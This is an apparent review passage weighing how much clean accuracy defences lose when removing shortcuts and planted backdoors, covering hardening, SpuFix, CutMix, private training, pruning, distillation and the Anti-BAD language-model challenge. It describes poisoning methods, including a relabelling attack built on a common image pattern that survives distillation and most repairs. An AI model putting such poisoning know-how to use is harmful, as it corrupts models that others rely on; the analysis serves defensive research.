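Both versions of the paper report a loss of clean accuracy of less than 2%, but their figures, which Tao and colleagues left unchanged in 2024, show losses of 2.03 points for patches and 1.05 for filter-like changes. Hardening worked well against the kind of trigger used in the retraining but poorly against others, so a defender would have to harden against both kinds to cover them, and the combined loss of accuracy is unknown. Even the fixed patch succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

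The last row is less worrying than it looks, because half of another picture contains core features of the other class. The researchers suggest that hardening removes low-level features the model has overfitted to, and that the half-picture attack doesn't rely on those features.

Nobody showed that the patches contained features that predict labels in clean data, so the two-point drop in accuracy may not come from ignoring shortcuts. The researchers also compared the hardened models with the original, not with a copy that had gone through the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures. Part of the drop may come from the retraining itself, or from having to learn many altered pictures with limited capacity. With only one model and one run of each kind, the difference between one point and two may mean little.

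Adversarial training, which doesn't target any particular trigger, reduced clean accuracy more than hardening did, although the comparison is rough because the data sets differ. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks trained to resist small pixel changes of different sizes. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 75.80%. In the network with the strongest training, patches worked only if they exceeded the patch size limit, but clean accuracy was only 56.13%. With weaker training, patches within the limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Results for filter-like triggers were erratic. They succeeded 20% of the time in a network with a clean accuracy of 70.43%, but 60% of the time in a network with stronger training. Overall, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 20 points without reliably removing natural backdoors.

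### Subtracting the bird feeder

Many ImageNet pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) that networks label pictures of feeders "hummingbird" even when they contain no bird. Unlike in the hardening experiment, people had identified this feature and confirmed that it isn't part of the class.

Their repair method, SpuFix, leaves the network's weights alone and corrects its scores. A network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The researchers split the score $f_k$ for class $k$ into a constant and a sum of contributions $\alpha_l$, each of which tracks one way in which the training pictures of that class vary. For hummingbirds, one contribution tracks the feeder. People looked at the ten most promising contributions for each class and marked those that responded to something other than the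 object. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes and produced 322 spurious features in 233 of them. SpuFix then subtracts the marked contributions wherever they are positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of spurious contributions for class $k$.

As a made-up example, suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "bee" and 12 for "hummingbird", with 5 of the 12 coming from the feeder. Subtracting the feeder's contribution lowers "hummingbird" to 7, so the network answers "bee". A real hummingbird on the same feeder might score 18 before the subtraction and 13 after it, so the answer stays the same. The subtraction can leave most clean answers unchanged because it changes only those that depended on the feeder's contribution.

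To measure how much networks depend on spurious features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 such features, all showing the feature without the class object. They then calculated how often a network gives a higher probability for the class to a real picture of it than to one of these photographs. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

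| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Decoy score before | Decoy score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| A second adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on more classes | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

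Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model because it changed the accuracy of the strongest networks by at most 0.1 points. But it also barely changed how much those networks depend on the spurious features. The two networks whose decoy scores improved most also lost the most accuracy, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The strong networks' results therefore show that slightly reducing dependence on these features barely affects accuracy, but not that the networks could ignore them completely without losing accuracy.

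The researchers consider the loss of 0.6 points a good sign. Cropping has removed the object from some test pictures labeled "puck" or "balance beam", and the network had used the surroundings to find the right label. Getting such pictures wrong better reflects what they show, but it still lowers clean accuracy. This shortcut is the only source of the label in these pictures, so no amount of training would let a model ignore the surroundings and still get them right, except by luck.

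Ignoring a shortcut can also correct mistakes on ordinary pictures. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". Subtracting the water's contribution from the fireboat score should help networks label fountains correctly, but make them miss some fireboats. Average accuracy can stay the same when these gains and losses cancel out.

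A broader training set reduced dependence on shortcuts more than SpuFix did. A ViT-B network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a clean accuracy of 81.1% and a decoy score of 0.850. Another, first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet in which bird feeders and flags have their own classes, had an accuracy of 86.0% and a score of 0.917. Because the second network had far more data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring shortcuts. But it suggests that accuracy and independence from shortcuts can improve together when the network is trained to distinguish the feeder from the bird.

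### When the method causes the loss

A network can lose accuracy because it no longer has a useful feature or because the removal method damages something else. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) separates these two causes. Its method, SITAR, injects noise during training so that the network stops depending on the shortcut. The researchers tested SITAR on coloured handwritten digits and varied $\rho$, the share of training pictures in which the colour matches the label.

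At $\rho = 0.5$, colour does not predict the label, so there is no shortcut to lose. SITAR still had an accuracy of 69% on data from the original distribution, compared with 74% for ordinary training. The five-point loss therefore comes from the method itself. The researchers call the trade-off modest and expected, though it is larger than any loss in the experiments on hardening, SpuFix or Khani and Liang's three tasks.

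At $\rho = 1$, colour always matches the label. An ordinarily trained network then scored 0% on test pictures where the link between colour and label had changed, so it must have been following colour alone. Such a network should be right nearly every time on pictures like the training set. SITAR's accuracy hardly varied with $\rho$ and stayed at 70% or above on the changed pictures. This implies that ignoring colour lowered accuracy on the original distribution by almost 30 points. The case is extreme and artificial, since few natural shortcuts match the label every time, but it shows how much accuracy can fall when the shortcut predicts labels much better than the remaining features do.

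Methods other than SITAR can also do damage of their own. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, showed that penalties meant to discourage shortcuts can also suppress the features that determine the label. They also identified conditions under which a penalty can eliminate a shortcut without suppressing those features. Outside those conditions, the measured loss overstates how much the shortcut contributed to accuracy.

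Repairing a finished network may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy from ignoring shortcuts, because the network may never have learned the core features properly. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained matching networks on two versions of the same data. In one experiment, every CIFAR-10 picture had a handwritten digit blended into its corner. The digit was random in the clean version and almost always indicated the class in the skewed version. They trained some layers on one version and the rest on the other to measure how much each part of the network contributed to errors on clean test data. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing core features.

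If natural shortcuts have the same effect, a repair like SpuFix, which only adjusts the final scores, can remove the shortcut's contribution but can't bring back core features that the later layers have lost, whereas retraining could. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the pattern varied a lot between data sets and network designs, so a repair that loses little accuracy on one network may lose much more on another. Their error rates don't directly measure the accuracy lost by ignoring a shortcut, because they tested the networks on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

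### Comparing the experiments

If a method leaves most of a model's dependence on shortcuts in place, its results provide little evidence of how removing that dependence would affect accuracy. The last column of the table therefore matters as much as the change in accuracy.

| Study | Feature | Method | Change in clean accuracy | Was the shortcut gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | Regions outside the object | Training with noise on those regions and guided attention | Slightly up | No, but dependence fell |
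| Khani and Liang | Earrings | Training without the tag | −1.0 point | Not shown; the earrings stay visible |
| Khani and Liang | Second digit | Training without its label | −0.6 points | No; the model still used the digit |
| Khani and Liang | Identity terms | Replacing the words before training | −1.1 points | Yes, for the 17 chosen terms |
| Tao and colleagues | Natural patch triggers, not shown to be shortcuts | Hardening | −2.0 points | No; patches still succeeded 27% of the time |
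| Neuhaus and colleagues | 322 spurious features | Subtracting their contributions | −0.7 to +0.1 points | No, but dependence fell |
| *Shortcut Invariance* | Colour that predicts nothing | Training with injected noise | −5 points | No shortcut existed in this setting |

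## How much clean accuracy do backdoor defences lose?

Defences against planted backdoors have reduced clean accuracy by between almost zero and more than 20 points, even when the trigger was a patch that never occurs in clean pictures. Ignoring such a patch can't reduce clean accuracy by itself, so the loss must come from how the defence works. It may add noise to the training, discard good examples or disturb weights used for the ordinary task.

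To measure this side effect, researchers can apply the same defence to an unpoisoned network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair lowers clean accuracy from 93.8% to 90.8% in a backdoored network and from 94% to 91% in an unpoisoned one. The three-point loss then has nothing to do with the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) recommends this comparison in its subtitle, "Weigh a Never-Poisoned Twin Before Reading Backdoor-Defense Costs". Reese and colleagues made it for three defences in the TrojAI programme, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made it for one in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Researchers often compare a repaired network only with itself before the repair.

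Equal losses of clean accuracy in the poisoned and unpoisoned networks don't prove that everything the defence removed was useless, because a defence that suppresses natural shortcuts will suppress them in both.

### Cutting up the trigger during training

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested whether common ways of varying the training pictures also stop backdoors. The best of them against a patch was CutMix, which copies a random rectangle from one picture onto another and mixes the two labels:

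$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first picture that stays visible. If a piece of a deer picture covers 30% of a truck picture, the label becomes 70% truck and 30% deer. The rectangle often covers the attacker's patch or cuts it in two, so the network has to learn to recognise the target class without the patch.

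The abstract reports that CutMix greatly weakened the attack and raised clean accuracy by 9%. The baseline for that gain is unusual because the attacker had put the patch on every training picture of the target class. An extended version, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gives averages over 20 runs for this attack and for a milder one that put the patch on 10% of the class. Both attacks left the labels unchanged.

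| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched | Attack success | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup (averaging pairs of pictures) | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 92.3% | 48.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
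| Filtering by activation clustering | 89.4% | 44.0% | not applicable | not applicable |

As in the clean-label attacks that altered most of a class, the network learned little about the class. One class makes up a tenth of the test set, so failing to recognise any of it would reduce accuracy from 94.3% to about 85%, which matches the observed drop. CutMix therefore gained its nine points by helping the network recognise a class that it had almost never recognised after the attack. Against the milder attack, which altered 1% of the whole training set, CutMix gained 0.8 points. Researchers developed CutMix to improve accuracy on ordinary data, so even this small gain may have nothing to do with the trigger.

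The two filtering defences delete training examples whose internal features look unusual, then retrain the network. They lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 and 4.9 points, but the attack still worked about as well as before. The network was still using the trigger, so avoiding it can't explain the lost accuracy.

### Adding noise to the training

Differentially private training limits the effect of each example and adds random noise to every update of the weights. If $D$ and $D'$ are training sets that differ in one example, $\mathcal{M}$ is the training procedure and $U$ is any set of possible results, the procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private when

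$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in U] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in U] + \delta$$

With $\delta = 0$, changing $l$ examples multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{l\epsilon}$. Suppose honest training has a 1% chance of producing a model that gives the attacker's label to a particular picture. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an attacker who alters 25 examples can raise this chance to at most about 12%. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the bound exceeds 100% once she alters five examples, so it no longer limits the attack. A useful guarantee therefore requires a small $\epsilon$, which means adding a lot of noise.

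Borgnia and colleagues compared private training with their own methods as defences against Witches' Brew. This attack makes faint changes to 1% of the training pictures so that the network misclassifies one chosen picture. It uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The last column below is for an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Success of adapted attack |
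|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Private, less noise | 91.3% | 77% | 86% |
| Private, more noise | 81.6% | 1% | 40% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Mixup with four pictures | 87.5% | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.1% | 5% | 20% |

(MaxUp makes several altered copies of each picture, here with a random area blacked out, and trains on the one that the network handles worst.)

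Private training stopped the ordinary attack only at a noise level that lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Two of Borgnia and colleagues' own methods cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but they lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. The paper's statement that these methods lose almost no accuracy is true only of the weaker ones. The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off fits the patch experiment much better than this one.

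The two approaches also work together. Borgnia and colleagues prove in the 2021 version that averaging $k$ pictures before adding noise gives a privacy guarantee at least $k$ times as strong as adding the same noise to single pictures. Each picture contributes only $1/k$ of the average, so less noise can hide it. They also note that private methods tend to stop more attacks in practice than they are guaranteed to stop, which is plausible because the guarantee must cover the worst possible attacker.

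### Votes among separate classifiers

A majority vote can also guarantee that a few poisoned examples don't change the prediction. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the defender splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes their most common prediction. Borgnia and colleagues count it among the certified defences, which an attacker can't break by adapting to them.

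The proof is short. Each example belongs to one part, so altering it can change the vote of only one classifier, provided that the alteration doesn't move it to a different part. If that classifier switches from the winning label to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the votes for the two leading labels. No attacker who alters $r$ examples can change the answer if

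$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r$$

If an attacker poisons 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, as in the checkerboard experiments, the guarantee with 50 classifiers covers a test picture only if at least 46 of them agree on it. This assumes that the others all choose the same wrong label. With 250 classifiers, 146 votes (58%) are enough. Using more classifiers therefore lets the defender tolerate more poison, but each one is weaker because it learns from only 200 pictures, 20 per class, instead of 1,000.

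This defence's accuracy loss is not evidence about the trigger, because each classifier has just as little data when the training set is clean. The loss is also large on the rare cases that a model has to memorise, since a picture that appears once in the training set can influence at most one classifier's vote.

### One backdoor, five repairs

Someone who downloads a trained network usually can't retrain it from scratch, so they have to repair it. Lee and colleagues tried five repair methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a *BadNets*-style patch trigger. They gave methods that need clean data 1% of it, following the settings of BackdoorBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences.

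| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 99.1% |
| Pruning by channel sensitivity | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-pruning (removing neurons, then retraining briefly) | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning (retraining briefly) | 52.5% | 0.7% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 64.1% | 99.5% |
| Merging with a pruned copy | 60.5% | 99.3% |

Three methods removed the same backdoor but lost 2.3, 6.3 and 24 points of clean accuracy. If the loss measured how much the trigger helped with the ordinary task, these figures should be similar. The other two methods lost 12 and 16 points and left the attack fully working. Lee and colleagues say they used each method's best configuration, but they didn't run these five repairs on an unpoisoned network. Attack success here refers only to the original trigger, and other patterns may still set off the backdoor in a network that passes this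 test.

Removal was harder with a different trigger, a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. Four of the five repairs left attack success above 87%, and clean accuracy still fell by 4 to 10 points.

### How much accuracy will the defender give up?

Most repairs have a setting that makes them gentler or harsher, such as the number of neurons to remove, so a single pair of figures for clean accuracy and remaining backdoor describes only one setting. Schneider and colleagues stopped each repair once it had lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%, then measured how much of the backdoor was left.

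Their triggers on ImageNet were black-and-white grids covering 3.8% of the picture. They tested four repairs on a ResNet-18, each with 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 pictures. Two were fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The others were Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, and neural attention distillation, which aligns the network's internal features with those of a fine-tuned copy. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, the repairs lowered attack success from 80.1% to between 70.1% and 73.9%. With 5,000 or 8,000, it stayed within one percentage point of its original 95%.

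Schneider and colleagues report that, with fine-tuning, attack success falls linearly as the permitted loss of clean accuracy grows. They add that this trade-off doesn't hold for every defence, because Neural Cleanse hardly lowers clean accuracy. However, it also hardly removed the backdoor in their tests.

Fine-tuning on about 40% of the clean training data, roughly 512,000 pictures, removed the backdoor completely without exceeding the 2% limit. This is evidence against explaining the linear trade-off by features shared between the trigger and the ordinary task, because the trigger was the same. The main change was the amount of clean data, though the researchers also raised the learning rate. A network that trains for long on 1% of its data tends to fit those pictures too closely and forget some of what it learned from the rest, which would explain the lost accuracy. Defenders with little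 clean data do face the trade-off, but it isn't a property of the trigger.

### Repairing networks that have no backdoor

The TrojAI competition tested defences on clean networks as well as poisoned ones, because a defender often doesn't know which kind they have. Its score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that a defence removes by the share of clean accuracy that it keeps:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

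A defence that reduces attack success (ASR) from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy (ACC) from 90% to 81% removes 80% of the attack success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so it scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. For a network without a backdoor, the first factor is fixed at 1, so the score depends only on how much clean accuracy the defence keeps.

Reese and colleagues list results for three defences on networks that classify street signs.

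| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspect pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The report's text gives the last fidelity score as 0.94.)

Pruning left the clean networks with an accuracy of only 51%. They had probably started at about 98%, since that was their accuracy after the third defence. These networks had no planted backdoor, so pruning must have destroyed weights needed for the ordinary task. The poor accuracy of the poisoned networks after pruning therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is hard to separate from the task.

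The other two defences leave the backdoor in place. Both use a second network, which takes as input the classifier's internal activations on the new picture and on 300 reference pictures. In the first defence, this network's output determines whether the picture is rejected. In the second, the network replaces the activations with corrected ones. The first defence loses more clean accuracy because rejecting a clean picture counts as a mistake.

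These results depend on favourable conditions. The second network learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, so its training covered many backdoors of the kind it was meant to stop. It also had suitable reference pictures. When Reese and colleagues took the reference pictures from a different domain in a separate test, clean accuracy dropped by 7.0 points on poisoned networks and 5.7 on clean ones, and attack success rose from 17.8% to 29.0%. The similar losses in the two groups again suggest that the method itself causes the loss.

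Selective amnesia, another TrojAI method, trains the network on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do the ordinary task. It then retrains the network on that task with a small, correctly labelled set. Any remaining loss of accuracy depends on how much clean data the defender has for this second stage.

After several years of such work, Reese and colleagues still say that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. They warn that a repaired network may remain partly vulnerable.

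### Distilling a clean student

Knowledge distillation provides the clearest measurement of how much clean accuracy a model loses when a planted trigger is removed. In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the student sees only clean images, it never encounters an artificial trigger and so can't learn how the teacher responds to it. Lee and colleagues distilled four backdoored ResNet-50 teachers into smaller ResNet-18 students on ImageNet, and did the same with an unpoisoned teacher as a control.

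| Trigger | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's attack success | Student's clean accuracy | Student's attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | not applicable | 70.5% | not applicable |
| Patch | 76.5% | 99.1% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| Reflection | 75.7% | 97.7% | 70.5% | 0.8% |
| Slight warping | 76.2% | 100.0% | 70.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended pattern | 76.0% | 99.9% | 70.4% | 0.1% |

For these artificial triggers, avoiding the backdoor had no measurable effect on clean accuracy. The four students of poisoned teachers ranged from 0.1 points worse to 0.5 points better than a control student, whose teacher was not poisoned. All five students were more than five points less accurate than their own teachers, including the control, which lost 6.2 points, because ResNet-18 is a smaller network. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 teacher and a student half as wide, and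 those four students were all within 0.2 points of the control. The differences from the control in both experiments are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### A trigger that clean data contain

Lee and colleagues designed an attack to survive distillation. Instead of inventing a trigger, the attacker looks for a pattern that many clean pictures already share. Let $\phi(x)$ be some part of a picture, such as a 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner, and let $d$ be a distance. The attacker chooses the prototype

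$$p^* = \arg\min_p\; \text{quantile}_\rho\,\{\,d(\phi(x), p)\,\}$$

which is the patch whose nearest fraction $\rho$ of pictures lie closest to it. With $\rho$ at 5%, it is the centre of the tightest group containing one picture in 20. The attacker changes the labels of those pictures to the target class and leaves their pixels alone. To trigger the backdoor later, she pastes the prototype into the corner of any picture. A second version uses the low frequencies of the picture, which describe its broad patterns of light and colour, with $\rho$ at 3%.

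Clean pictures contain the pattern, so they expose the student to the teacher's response to it. After distillation, the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time with the corner patch and 96.7% with the low frequencies.

The corner version of this backdoor lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy by 3.6 points, and the frequency version lowered it by 2.1. Some loss is unavoidable because some clean test pictures also contain the pattern, as with the corner-pixel trigger in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. For a network with 76.7% accuracy, the expected loss is about 3.8 points if 5% of the pictures contain the pattern and 2.3 points if 3% do.

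Removing the backdoor should recover this lost accuracy, and in one case it apparently did. Pruning by channel sensitivity removed the corner version of the backdoor from a ResNet-18 and raised clean accuracy from 67.2% to 70.1%, close to the unpoisoned network's 69.8%. The same method raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.1% to 78.4%. That is higher than the unpoisoned network's 76.7%, so the researchers may have tested the repaired networks on a different sample of images.

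The frequency version was much harder to remove. On the ResNet-50, it still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time after each of the five repairs. On the ResNet-18, only fine-tuning reduced its success rate to a few per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%.

The false labels seem to have created the link between this trigger and the target class, as with jeans in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. The attacker chose the pattern because it was common, without checking which class it went with, and in tests on 100 ImageNet classes the attack worked for all three targets that the researchers tried. Lee and colleagues found that the internal channels behind the backdoor are also active on ordinary pictures, whereas those behind artificial triggers are mostly inactive, so a repair that shuts down the backdoor's channels could do more damage. This may explain why the trigger resists removal,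 but channels can be active on ordinary pictures without the trigger predicting the target class.

The attack also raises doubts about varying the training pictures as a general defence. Lee and colleagues distilled the ResNet-50 into a small transformer, using CutMix, mixup and random distortions throughout training. The frequency version of the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time, and the student's clean accuracy was 74.2%, the same as with an unpoisoned teacher. Cutting a rectangle out of a picture can remove a patch, but it changes the picture's overall light and colour less. This doesn't directly test Borgnia and colleagues' method, because the student learned from a backdoored teacher and not from poisoned labels.

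### Treating the trigger as a shortcut in text

Denoised Product-of-Experts, a 2023 defence for text classifiers, assumes from the start that a trigger is a shortcut. It trains a small, shallow model alongside the main one, in the expectation that the shallow model will pick up the easiest cues, including the trigger. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{shallow}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)$$

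Afterwards the owner uses only the main model. The "denoised" part of the method deals with the false labels that the attacker left in the training set.

Suppose a triggered review has the false label "positive", and the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5. Trained alone, the main model would get a push towards "positive" in proportion to its error, $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the shallow model has already learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, the normalised product is also 0.99. The push then shrinks to 0.01, so the example does little to teach the main model the trigger.

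The same mechanism applies to every easy cue. If the word "refreshing" leads the shallow model to answer "positive" with a probability of 0.9, the main model gets a push of 0.1 from that review, a fifth of the usual amount. "Refreshing" is a core feature in a film review, so the main model would learn less from words it needs. With this type of defence, unlike pruning or private training, a loss of clean accuracy could result from avoiding predictive features. Running the defence on unpoisoned reviews would show how much accuracy is lost, and one could then check which words the model had stopped using.

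*BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes another defence for text classifiers, which uses a large language model to generate likely triggers. Across three data sets and four kinds of trigger, it preserved an average of 96.3% of the original clean accuracy. A classifier that starts at 93% would therefore lose about 3.4 points. The researchers also tested the method with individual components removed, which helps show where such losses come from. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the full method left clean accuracy at 89.5% and attack success at 29.1%. Without its reward feedback, clean accuracy was 37 points lower, at 52.3%, and attack success rose to 99.7%.

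### The Anti-BAD results

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) was a competition to repair language models under realistic constraints. According to its *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, teams had no access to the training data, no knowledge of the backdoors and no clean model for comparison. Its *Starter Kit* states that they received three backdoored models for each task, based on designs such as Llama and Qwen. There were two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification.

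The leaderboard gives the geometric mean of a model's utility (its performance on clean inputs) and its success in blocking the backdoor. The table compares the winning team with two references, a model trained on clean data for each task and a simple repair that averages the weights of the backdoored models.

| | Overall | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Classification 1 | Classification 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 |
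|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 91.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| Clean-trained model | 87.5 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 71.1 |
| Averaged weights | 81.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 62.4 |

The organisers point out that the winner scored higher than the clean-trained model, but the score combines utility with backdoor blocking, so it can't establish that the repair lost no utility. A score of 90 could mean 90% on both measures, or 81% utility with the backdoor completely blocked. Since neither measure can exceed 100%, the winner's 95.5 on the first classification task implies a utility of at least 91.2%. The clean-trained model's 88.2 implies at least 77.7%, so its true utility could be well above or well below the winner's. A clean model can also lose points for blocking, because it will give the attacker's answer to some triggered inputs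 by mistake.

On the generation tasks, even the averaged weights beat the clean-trained model, as did eight of the nine teams on the first of these tasks. Averaging may work because the three models carry different backdoors, so each backdoor is reduced to a third of its original weight. On classification, averaging did much worse than clean training, and the published scores don't show whether the averaged models had kept their backdoors or lost their utility.
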